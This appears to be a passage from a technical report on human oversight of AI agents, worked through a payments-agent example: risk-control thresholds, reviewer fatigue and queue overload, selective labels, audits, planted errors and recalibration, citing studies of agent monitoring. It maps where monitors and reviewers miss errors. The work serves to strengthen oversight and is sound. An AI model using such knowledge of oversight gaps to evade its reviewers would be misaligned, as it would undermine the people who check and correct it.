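Several 2026 papers adapt the method to agents. *CORA* (2026) limits harmful actions by agents that operate mobile apps. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores complete runs, so it counts errors in early lookups as well as in the final answer. It notes that sending every case to a person may be safe but isn't useful. It lets the operator trade some of the remaining risk against the number of interventions.

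### What the labels can support

All these guarantees depend on accurate labels. If the people who label past payments miss half of the errors, a true error rate of 0.5% looks like 0.25%. They would then find three or fewer errors in 1,600 payments about 43% of the time, so a pass would be very weak evidence that the error rate is low. The company therefore needs to check labelled payments much more thoroughly than in the ten-minute review, by calling the warehouse and searching for debit memos. Even at $10 each, 1,600 labels would cost $16,000.

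In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this expense with a procedure that tests whether an error rate exceeds a limit. For each case, the procedure decides whether to ask a language model, a person or both. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the model. They warn against relying on a model just because its average agreement with people is high, since the test has to account for the model's remaining errors.

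Some error limits would take too long to verify, even with perfect labels. To exempt a class of large payments from review, the company would have to show that the class's error rate is below 0.1%. That requires checking 2,995 payments without finding an error. The company makes only 200 large payments a month, so this would take about 15 months.

### If future payments are different

The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. The binomial test requires both sets of cases to come independently from the same distribution. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, as do the alarm thresholds for anomaly detectors. A new type of supplier or a new version of the agent's model can break this assumption without visible signs.

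A moderate change may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. But the kind of question and the judges stayed the same. If the company's warehouse stopped recording returns promptly, far more invoices would look correct when they weren't, and the old labels wouldn't reflect the change.

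Checking the guarantee repeatedly weakens it, just as testing several thresholds does. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a limit that holds at all times, not just at one planned check. In a test on maths problems with an error limit of 40%, the system released 88% of its answers to the easiest problems and 6% of those to the hardest. A payments team would need a limit around a hundred times stricter.

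*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. Its threshold changes as reviewers find errors. Reviewers check every case with a confidence below the threshold and a random share of those above it. The aim is to keep the share of all errors that nobody reviews near a chosen level.

Suppose that level is 20%, and reviewers spot-check 5% of the cases above the threshold. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 such errors, 19 of which nobody saw, so it raises the threshold sharply. With a step size of 0.01, the increase is 0.01 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.2) / 0.05, or 0.15. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, because reviewers are already catching errors there. If reviewers find no errors, the threshold doesn't change.

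This works even if the confidence scores are poor, although the company then has to review more cases. But the company's errors are so rare that the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With these settings, the share of unreviewed errors stays within 120 / n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors so far. After one month and 100 errors, that margin is 120 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. After a year and 1,200 errors, the share is within 10 percentage points of the 20% target. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer corrects every error, but the clerk in the payments example misses half.

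### When errors spread

The cost rule treats each payment separately, but an unreviewed error can lead to others. If the agent pays an invoice under an expired cleaning contract, the payment enters the supplier's history, and next month the agent may treat it as evidence that the contract is still running.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book in preprint, propose a simple model of this:

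average cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

The share of actions that nobody reviews is a, the cost of a review is c, and the expected harm from one unreviewed action is h. The factor β (beta) describes how strongly errors spread. If β is 0, the company should review everything when h is greater than c, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors spread, reviewing some of the actions can be cheapest even when h is smaller than c, and the best unreviewed share is:

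a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

The book's example sets β at 1.5 and the harm at a third of the review cost, and it gives 78% as the best share of actions to leave unreviewed. The formula gives 67% for those values, so people should review a third of the actions instead of about a fifth. The 78% would be right if the harm were 30% of the review cost.

For the company's small payments, h is $4 (1% of $400) and c is $10. With the same β, the best unreviewed share is 50%. The average cost is then $8.50 per payment, compared with $10 if the company reviews all of them or none. This result contradicts the earlier one that unflagged small payments aren't worth reviewing, and following it would add thousands of reviews a month.

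But the model assumes that reviewers catch every error. If the clerk catches half, and the missed errors spread as they would without review, reviewing half of the payments costs $11.38 per payment and reviewing all of them costs $13.50. Reviewing none still costs $10 and is now the cheapest choice. Routine review of small payments would save money only if β were above 2. The model also treats all payments as equally risky, so it doesn't account for the option of reviewing only flagged ones.

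Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, and they offer the model as an illustration. A company could start to estimate β by tracing each error it discovers and counting how many later decisions relied on it. Until it has that count, a limit on each supplier's running total stops a repeated mistake more reliably than a threshold based on a guess.

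## What happens when reviewers have more cases than they can read?

A looser review threshold sends the clerk more cases, which leaves less time and attention for each one. The clerk's catch rate therefore depends on the threshold, but the cost rule for setting thresholds treats it as fixed.

In the payments example, a clerk reads all 200 large payments and the 223 small ones that the detector flags. About 31 of these 423 payments are wrong, and the clerk stops about 16. Suppose the company loosens the alarm so that it catches half of the wrong small payments instead of 30%, while the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%. The clerk now has 1,219 payments to read:

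| | Stricter alarm | Looser alarm, same catch rate | Looser alarm, catch rate halves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews a month | 423 | 1,219 | 1,219 |
| Wrong payments among them | 31 | 51 | 51 |
| Clerk's catch rate | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Errors stopped | 16 | 26 | 13 |
| Losses prevented | $25,900 | $29,800 | $14,900 |

The fall to 25% is an invented figure. The looser alarm stops fewer errors than the stricter one only if the catch rate drops below about 31%. It prevents less in dollar losses if the rate drops below 43%, because the same overworked clerk also reads the large payments. Even if the catch rate stayed at 50%, the 796 extra reviews would cost $7,960 and prevent only about $3,920 in losses.

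Too little time could easily cause such a fall. Suppose the clerk has four hours a day for reviews, or about 87 hours a month, which is enough for 522 ten-minute reviews. To get through 1,219, the clerk would have to average just over four minutes each. Attention can also fade over a long session, as it did for Anthropic's testers.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this problem for a coding agent. The single-author preprint uses 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model score each action's risk, and any action at or above a threshold goes to a simulated reviewer. The probability that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

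r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, 80% at the 35th action and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried three capacities and looked for the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
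|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, escalating about two thirds of the actions was safer than escalating all of them. But the best share, 64%, still meant escalating 80 of the 125 actions, far more than the reviewer's capacity. The automated scoring was so weak on these cases that it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. An exhausted reviewer who catches 20% is better than no review.

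Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not test the result on people. This assumption largely explains the result, because a reviewer who gets worse with every case beyond capacity will eventually do harm by taking on more. The curve also generously assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at the start. Turan reports that reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These reviewers were language models too, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. The cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

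The order of the queue also matters. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, escalating more could never make Turan's system less safe, because the extra actions would come last and the reviewer would still catch at least a fifth of the dangerous ones among them. Escalating more does harm when the reviewer tires on harmless actions before reaching a dangerous one. A coding agent often needs an answer immediately, but invoices can wait until the afternoon, so the company can sort them and have the clerk read the large ones first. Sorting may not remove the harm entirely, because a person who sees a long queue may hurry from the start.

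### Choosing who reviews what

With several reviewers, a company has to decide who gets each case. If it sends each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, a person who is best at everything will get every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes limited capacity as a blind spot of such methods and points out that the best reviewer for a case may not be the best choice for the team.

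Suppose a senior clerk catches 70% of errors in any invoice, while a junior clerk catches 60% in invoices for goods but only 20% in those for services. Each has time for one more invoice, and one of each type is waiting, each with one error. The two clerks catch 0.9 errors on average if the senior clerk takes the invoice for goods, and 1.3 if the senior clerk takes the one for services.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that automates this choice for suspicious applications to open a bank account. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. A second learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given application correctly, and the training gives more weight to costly errors. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch at once, within a limit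 on the number of cases each analyst can receive. The limit applies to a batch, such as a day's work, because a monthly limit would allow an analyst to receive far too many cases on one day.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF in six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, and report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than an earlier method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random. The nine analysts were synthetic, and their error rates did not rise with their workload. Alves and colleagues also warn that a skilled analyst who receives the hardest cases will seem to get worse. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases so that managers can compare them fairly.

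Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add fatigue. Their system, FALCON, divides image-classification tasks between an AI model and one simulated expert. The expert's accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases the expert has handled, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, peak accuracy is 100%, the floor is 70% and k is 0.1. If m is 37.5, accuracy is 85% after 37.5 cases and about 73% after 60.

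FALCON uses the image and the number of cases the expert has already handled to choose whether each case goes to the expert or stays with the AI model. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for every correct final answer and a penalty if the share of cases sent to the expert falls outside a set range. It may therefore send a hard image to the expert early in a session, when the expert is fresh, but leave the same image to the AI model later on.

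FALCON was more accurate than four methods that ignore fatigue. Averaged over all ways of dividing the work, it beat the best of them by 0.8 percentage points when trained for an expert who stayed accurate, and by 5.0 points when trained for one who tired quickly. The larger gain is consistent with FALCON adapting to fatigue, but the experts in these tests followed the kind of fatigue curve it had trained on.

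Zhang and colleagues also used a curve measured in real people. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, radiologists' correct recall rate, roughly their catch rate, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This relative fall of 15% is far smaller than in Turan's formula, which reaches its floor of 20% long before the 100th review. If the clerk's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 50% to 42%, the looser alarm would stop about 22 errors, more than the stricter one. With the drop that Anthropic measured, from about 17% to 5%, the looser alarm would stop about 7. Nobody has measured the curve for people who review an agent's payments, so the company would have to measure its own clerks' catch rates.

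### How much review a target requires

A company can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how many reviewers that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for agents that audit medical records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives an answer and a confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is:

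reliability = (1 − v) × a + v × h

Here v is the share of cases that go to a clinician, a is the share that are right among the cases the system accepts without review, and h is the share that end up right among the reviewed cases.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%, because its confidence better separated its wrong answers from its right ones. For a company with few reviewers, that separation can matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

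The clinicians' success rate is an assumption, and the amount of review needed depends heavily on it. Suppose an agent is right 72.5% of the time, and the system picks the cases for review at random. If reviewers get 90% right, the system reaches 76% when they review 20% of cases. If they get 80% right, they have to review 47%, and if they get 75% right, even reviewing everything isn't enough. (The published shares also include a safety margin, because the system has to show with statistical confidence that it meets the target.)

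More reviews can tire the reviewers, which lowers their success rate, and the target then requires still more reviews. Chatrath and colleagues propose calculating the lowest success rate at which a system still qualifies. A company could compare that figure with its reviewers' performance on busy days as well as quiet ones.

### How waiting times grow

Even a reviewer who never tires can fall behind. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait for a single reviewer if cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others:

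average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the available time that reviews take up. As it approaches 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For the clerk with time for 522 reviews of ten minutes, the waits are:

| Reviews a month | Share of time used | Average wait, in reviewing time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 261 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 423 | 81% | 43 minutes |
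| 470 | 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 496 | 95% | 3 hours |
| 517 | 99% | 16.5 hours |

A 16.5-hour wait is about four working days if the clerk reviews for four hours a day. The last 21 reviews in the table add more to the wait than the first 496, because a fully occupied clerk has no time to catch up after a busy morning or a difficult case. Real invoices also arrive in bursts at the end of the month, which makes the waits longer. If two clerks share one queue and both are busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 43 minutes instead of 90 minutes, because a slow case no longer blocks everything behind it.

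When more than 522 payments a month need review, the queue keeps growing. With the looser alarm and ten-minute reviews, it would grow by 697 payments a month. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), includes oversight that reaches capacity before people can intervene in its list of failure modes.

### What to do with a full queue

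Suppose illness halves the clerk's time for a month. The clerk can read 261 of the 423 payments, so 162 remain.

The company should first rank the queue by the loss each review is likely to prevent. That is about $100 for a large payment and $26 for a flagged small one, so the clerk reads all 200 large payments and 61 of the small ones. The unread small payments cost the company about $4,300 in errors that the clerk would have stopped. If some cases take much longer than others, the ranking should use the loss prevented per minute. But ranking by money puts decisions that affect someone's rights near the bottom, so those need a separate queue with reserved time.

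It can delay the 162 payments until the clerk returns, which leads to late fees and annoys suppliers. Delay works only if the shortage is temporary, and even then clearing the backlog would take about seven weeks, because the clerk normally has time for only 99 extra reviews a month.

The system can also refuse every payment that nobody has read. About 21 of the 162 small payments are wrong. Refusing all 162 would save about $8,500 but cost $14,100, because the other 141 are correct and we assumed earlier that each wrongful stop costs $100. Stopping a large payment, however, prevents an average loss of $200 and costs about $99, so unread large payments should stay on hold.

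If the company slows the agent to 62% of its normal volume, the agent will send the clerk only as many cases as the clerk can review. Overload then won't lower the clerk's catch rate, and the company can see the effect of the shortage of review time. But this delays all payments, including the 96% that would not have gone to the clerk, unless staff make them by hand.

A temporary clerk could read the 162 payments for $1,620 and prevent about $4,300 in losses, so hiring looks like the best choice here. That assumes the temporary clerk is as good as the regular one and needs no training.

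The worst option is to approve a payment automatically when its time in the queue runs out. If the clerk reads payments in the order they arrive, 38% of them expire, including about 77 large ones. This costs the company about $9,900 in losses that a full review would have prevented, more than twice as much as with ranking. It also hides the problem, because payments go out on time and the queue never looks full, even as more payments skip review when the clerk gets busier. The company may still decide to pay the 162 small invoices unread, since refusing them costs more. But it should use ranking to choose which payments go unread, exclude large ones and record the invoices as unread.

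### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

Reviewers are more tempted to refuse by default when someone else bears the consequences. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. The software, a matching program rather than an AI agent, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. Former employees said Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

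That adds up to about 100 hours of work. At ten minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 140 doctors full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna should have paid many of these claims under the cost rule. Former executives said a normal refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, and Muney confirmed that paying small claims used to be cheaper. PXDX made refusing them cheaper than paying by removing most of the cost of the review. In one presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

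Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It declined to answer further questions. The Hospitalist reports that two members later sued over the system.

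The claim that doctors did not open files rests partly on anonymous former employees, and Cigna disputes it. But the average of 1.2 seconds comes from the company's own documents, and nobody can read a medical file in that time. The documents do not show how many refusals were wrong. One patient appealed twice over a $350 blood test, and an outside doctor ruled seven months after the test that it had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong refusals would probably have gone uncorrected, and the patients would have paid for the care themselves.

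## How can an operator find out what the backstops miss?

At the end of the month, the company knows that its clerk reviewed 423 payments and stopped about 16 wrong ones. It doesn't know about the other 84 wrong payments, because the clerk either approved them or never saw them.

### Why review results mislead

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which discusses bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that predicts well for them may do badly for the rest. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the system people want to improve.

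In the payments example, people review only the escalated payments. Suppose a manager judges the detector by the share of its flags that the clerk confirms. The clerk confirms about 15 of the 223 flagged small payments, or 7%, which seems poor. The manager tightens the alarm so that it catches 20% of errors instead of 30% and flags 0.5% of correct payments instead of 2%. The clerk then confirms 10 of 68 flags, or 14%. The detector looks twice as good, but 5 more wrong payments go out each month, which costs the company $1,960 and saves only $1,550 in reviews.

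Human verdicts can be much scarcer than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of agents that work inside Anthropic. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 transcripts. Even perfect verdicts on those 50 couldn't show how many harmful transcripts the monitors missed.

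Better rules for dividing cases between people and software don't solve the problem either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such rules depend on knowing how accurate each side is, which nobody can assess on unlabelled cases. Statisticians call a related problem verification bias. Ham and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, which showed that if an initial screen determines which cases get a definitive check, the analysis has to account for that.

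Unlike the court, the company can recover the missing verdicts, because an auditor can reopen a completed payment and find out whether it was right, though this takes work. The court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Random audits

The simplest remedy is to thoroughly check a random sample of completed payments. An auditor can take longer than the clerk's ten minutes and use records that didn't exist on the day of the payment, such as a debit memo the warehouse entered a week late.

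If auditors check 300 payments and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the probability of a clean sample is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, by the same binomial calculation used earlier for review thresholds. If the auditors catch only half of the errors, they would find errors in about 1% of payments when the true rate is 2%, so a clean sample shows only that the true rate is below about 2%.

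Finding no errors in an audit of 300 payments is weak evidence that few errors get through. The detector leaves 9,577 small payments unflagged, and about 69 of them (0.7%) are wrong. An auditor who catches every error would still find none in 300 of these payments 12% of the time, and one who catches half would find none 34% of the time. A clean audit of 300 doesn't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean about 96 errors and $38,000 in losses a month.

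The US government audits real payment decisions in this way. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Auditors re-examine each household's case file, interview the household again and collect new information. They record where each error arose and what caused it.

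*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these records to simulate ways of choosing cases for review before benefits go out. The simulated AI tool could detect a mistyped wage, because the pay stub is in the file, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. An auditor who only reread the file would miss that job too. Under the main assumptions, reviewing the riskiest cases cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. However, Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI tool's accuracy and did not measure it.

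Even audit data can be selective. The public SNAP files omit households found to be ineligible, and the error rates Chohlas-Wood calculated from these files are generally a few percentage points below the official rates.

### Audits weighted towards high stakes

A random sample of 300 payments would contain only about 6 large ones, although large payments account for half of the losses. The company could instead audit 100 of the 199 large payments that the clerk approved and 200 of the 9,577 unflagged small ones. (This leaves out the flagged small payments that the clerk approved, which would need a sample of their own.)

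Suppose the auditors find one error in each group. Together the two errors cost $20,400, or $68 per audited payment. Multiplying $68 by all 9,776 payments gives about $665,000, more than eight times what all the company's errors cost in a month. The result is so high because the auditors checked half of the large payments but only one in 48 of the small ones. To correct for this, the company divides each loss by the probability that the auditors would select that payment:

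estimated total loss = Σ (loss / probability of selection)

The large error counts for $20,000 / (100/199), or $39,800, and the small one for $400 / (200/9,577), or about $19,200. The total estimate is about $59,000, reasonably close to the $47,440 that these two groups actually lose in the example. But the estimate rests on only two errors, and it would have been about $19,200 if the auditors had missed the large one. The company should therefore combine several months of results before acting on the estimate.

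The correction works only if every payment had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on similar conditions. Each case must have some chance of receiving a label, and among cases that look alike in the data, whether a case gets a label must be unrelated to the true answer. A random draw within each group meets both conditions, but auditing whatever looks suspicious does not. If the company never audits one trusted supplier, no weighting can recover the errors in payments to that supplier.

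### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same payments separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, examined the method for software inspections. The basic formula is:

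estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

If A finds 20 errors, B finds 15 and 10 of them are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. B found half of the errors that A found, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors, so B's 15 should be half of the total. Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain undetected. For small numbers, El Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 29.5.

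Both versions assume that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of equally able inspectors who checked documents with 30 defects. An inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one:

| Hard defects among the 30 | Median estimate with Chapman's formula |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29 |
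| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 13 |

The estimates are too low because both inspectors find the same easy defects, and the large overlap makes them look thorough. The estimates are also too low when both inspectors miss the same kind of defect. If the company has another 20 wrong payments for returned goods and neither clerk looks at debit memos, the estimate stays at 30 when the true total is 50.

The method is also expensive where errors are rare. Two clerks would each have to read about 4,200 unflagged payments to cover 30 errors, which would cost $84,000. It makes more sense for the 223 flagged small payments, which contain 29 errors. A second clerk for these costs $2,230 a month. If the two clerks' misses are independent, the second would stop about 7 errors that the first missed, worth $2,900, and comparing their results would show whether the first clerk catches half of the errors. The comparison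 can't show how many errors the detector never flagged.

### Planted errors

A company can test its detector and its clerks by planting errors itself, because it then knows in advance how many there are to find. Wu tested automated checks in much the same way, by deliberately breaking the rules they protect.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so comparing the systems' results could not have revealed them. The payment for the pumps also involves an omission, since the debit memo is missing from the documents. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how closely the planted errors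 resemble real ones.

Airports have used planted errors for many years. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the security officer reports it and gives immediate feedback. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at a European airport and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

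Officers who spotted more planted images also found more of the real items, so planted-image scores are useful for comparing officers or tracking changes over time. But officers did better on the planted images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. A company should therefore expect its clerks to catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

Some planted images also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images to 83 officers. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Officers spotted misaligned items more easily, but without them the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

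When staff plant errors in payments, choosing unrepresentative errors is probably a bigger risk than making them look unrealistic. Staff can plant only errors they have thought of, and a wrong total is easier to think of than a missed return recorded in another system. The company should start with real errors from its own past. It can change the names and dates, put the payments in the clerk's queue and have software block them whatever the clerk decides. To test the detector, the company has to run the agent on altered records in a test system, because the detector scores the agent's run, not the invoice. It should also check that the alterations leave no traces the detector could recognise.

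In the early years of the airport study, when officers missed more than 10% of the planted images, about 100 images per officer gave a minimally reliable score. Over the whole study, officers needed 214 images on average to reach the reliability recommended for scores that have consequences for the person. If the company adds 42 planted errors a month to the clerk's queue, at a monthly cost of $420, it will have 100 in under two and a half months. A clerk who catches 50 of 100 probably catches between 40% and 60% of such errors in the long run.

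Planted errors may also counter the low-prevalence effect, but Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. A clerk who learns that a suspicious payment isn't a test could make the same mistake.

### Complaints, reversals and reconciliations

An operator can learn of some errors without an audit. A supplier may complain that it received too little, or a bank may reverse a duplicate payment. Accountants also reconcile accounts by comparing the company's ledger with statements from its bank and suppliers. This could well reveal the payment for the pumps, because the supplier's statement should include a credit for the returned goods.

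These outcomes are easy to collect and can include errors that nobody would have thought to plant. But they are also selective, because suppliers have more reason to complain about an underpayment than an overpayment. Naveed and colleagues list validating such indirect measures as one of six directions for improving monitoring.

Late outcomes also make recent months look better than they were. Suppose half of the errors that ever surface do so within 30 days of payment. If 12 errors in June's payments surfaced within 30 days, the company should expect about 24 to surface eventually. It should count each error in the month of the payment, not the month it was discovered. Otherwise, a change that lets more errors through will look harmless until complaints arrive.

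When an error surfaces, the company should look up whether the detector flagged the payment and whether the clerk saw it. If the detector flagged 6 of 20 such errors, its estimated catch rate is 30%, at least for errors that tend to surface.

### When to move a threshold

For the cost rule, the operator can estimate the error probability from audits and the clerk's catch rate from planted errors. If the clerk catches 50% of errors, reviewing a small payment is worthwhile when its error probability is above 5%.

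Suppose auditors check 200 small payments with anomaly scores just below the alarm level and find 14 errors, or 7%. If reviewing such a payment costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $14, the company should lower the alarm level to include these payments. But the true error rate could be from about 4% to 11%, so it would be sensible to lower the level in small steps and check each step with new audits.

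Now suppose the clerk catches only 30% of the planted errors. The threshold for small payments then rises to 8.3%, so the company should send fewer of them to the clerk. But first it should find out why the clerk misses so many errors. If the clerk can't see the debit memos, giving the clerk access would be better than reducing reviews.

### When to recalibrate

A new model or an edited system prompt can change the agent's error rate, its stated confidence and what a healthy run looks like. The operator should test its old thresholds on the new version before relying on them. A new model made Dubey's monitor almost useless until Dubey recalibrated it, though smaller changes may do less harm.

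Before the new version pays anyone, the company can run both versions on the same stored payments, including some with planted errors. If the two versions' decisions, confidence and anomaly scores are similar, the company can keep the thresholds for now and audit more payments in the first month. If they differ, it has to collect new healthy runs and recalculate the thresholds.

The first live payments provide a quick check. The detector normally flags 2.3% of small payments, so it should flag four or five of the first 200. Ten or more flags would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The operator also needs to rerun the planted errors, because a normal number of flags doesn't prove that the detector still catches errors.

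The company should run the same tests when it adds tools or data sources, since these also change the agent's runs. If the provider can update the model without notice, the company should rerun a fixed set of payments every week. It should also remeasure the clerk's catch rate after introducing a new review screen or when the queue gets much longer, because either can change that rate even if the agent stays the same.

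### The payments example from end to end

With its original settings, the company loses money to errors in two places (the averages include fractions of a payment):

| What happens to the wrong payments | Number a month | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| The clerk stops them | 15.7 | $25,880 prevented |
| The clerk reviews and approves them | 15.7 | $25,880 |
| The clerk never sees them | 68.6 | $27,440 |
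| Total | 100 | $79,200 |

The backstops catch about 16% of the wrong payments but prevent about a third of the losses, and the reviews cost roughly $4,200. The detector didn't flag most of the errors that get through. The errors the clerk misses cost almost as much as those the detector misses, because they include, on average, one large payment a month.

To see which improvement would save the most, suppose the company could halve the share of errors that one layer misses and leave the others as they are. The detector would catch 65% of errors in small payments instead of 30%, the clerk would catch 75% instead of 50%, or the semantic check would catch 90% of the original 500 wrong payments instead of 80%:

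| Improvement | Wrong payments that go out | Losses | Cost of reviews | Monthly saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84 | $53,320 | $4,230 | |
| Detector | 67 | $46,460 | $4,580 | $6,500 |
| Clerk | 76 | $40,380 | $4,230 | $12,900 |
| Semantic check | 42 | $26,660 | $4,100 | $26,800 |

The better semantic check saves the most because it halves the number of errors of both sizes that reach the backstops. The better detector stops more errors than the better clerk, but it saves only half as much because it affects only small payments. If the clerk needed twice as long per review to reach 75%, the saving would fall to $8,700, still more than the detector's.

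These savings don't include the cost of making the improvements, and halving the misses may be much harder for one layer than for another. The calculation also assumes that the better semantic check raises no extra false alarms and that the clerk stays just as attentive when errors become rarer.

The company might try to improve the semantic check by adding the second checking model considered earlier. Before running costs, that model would save about $18,700 a month if the correlation between the two models' misses is 0.56, but only about $5,400 if it is 0.875, which is less than the better detector would save. The company can estimate the correlation before buying the second model by giving both models the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss.
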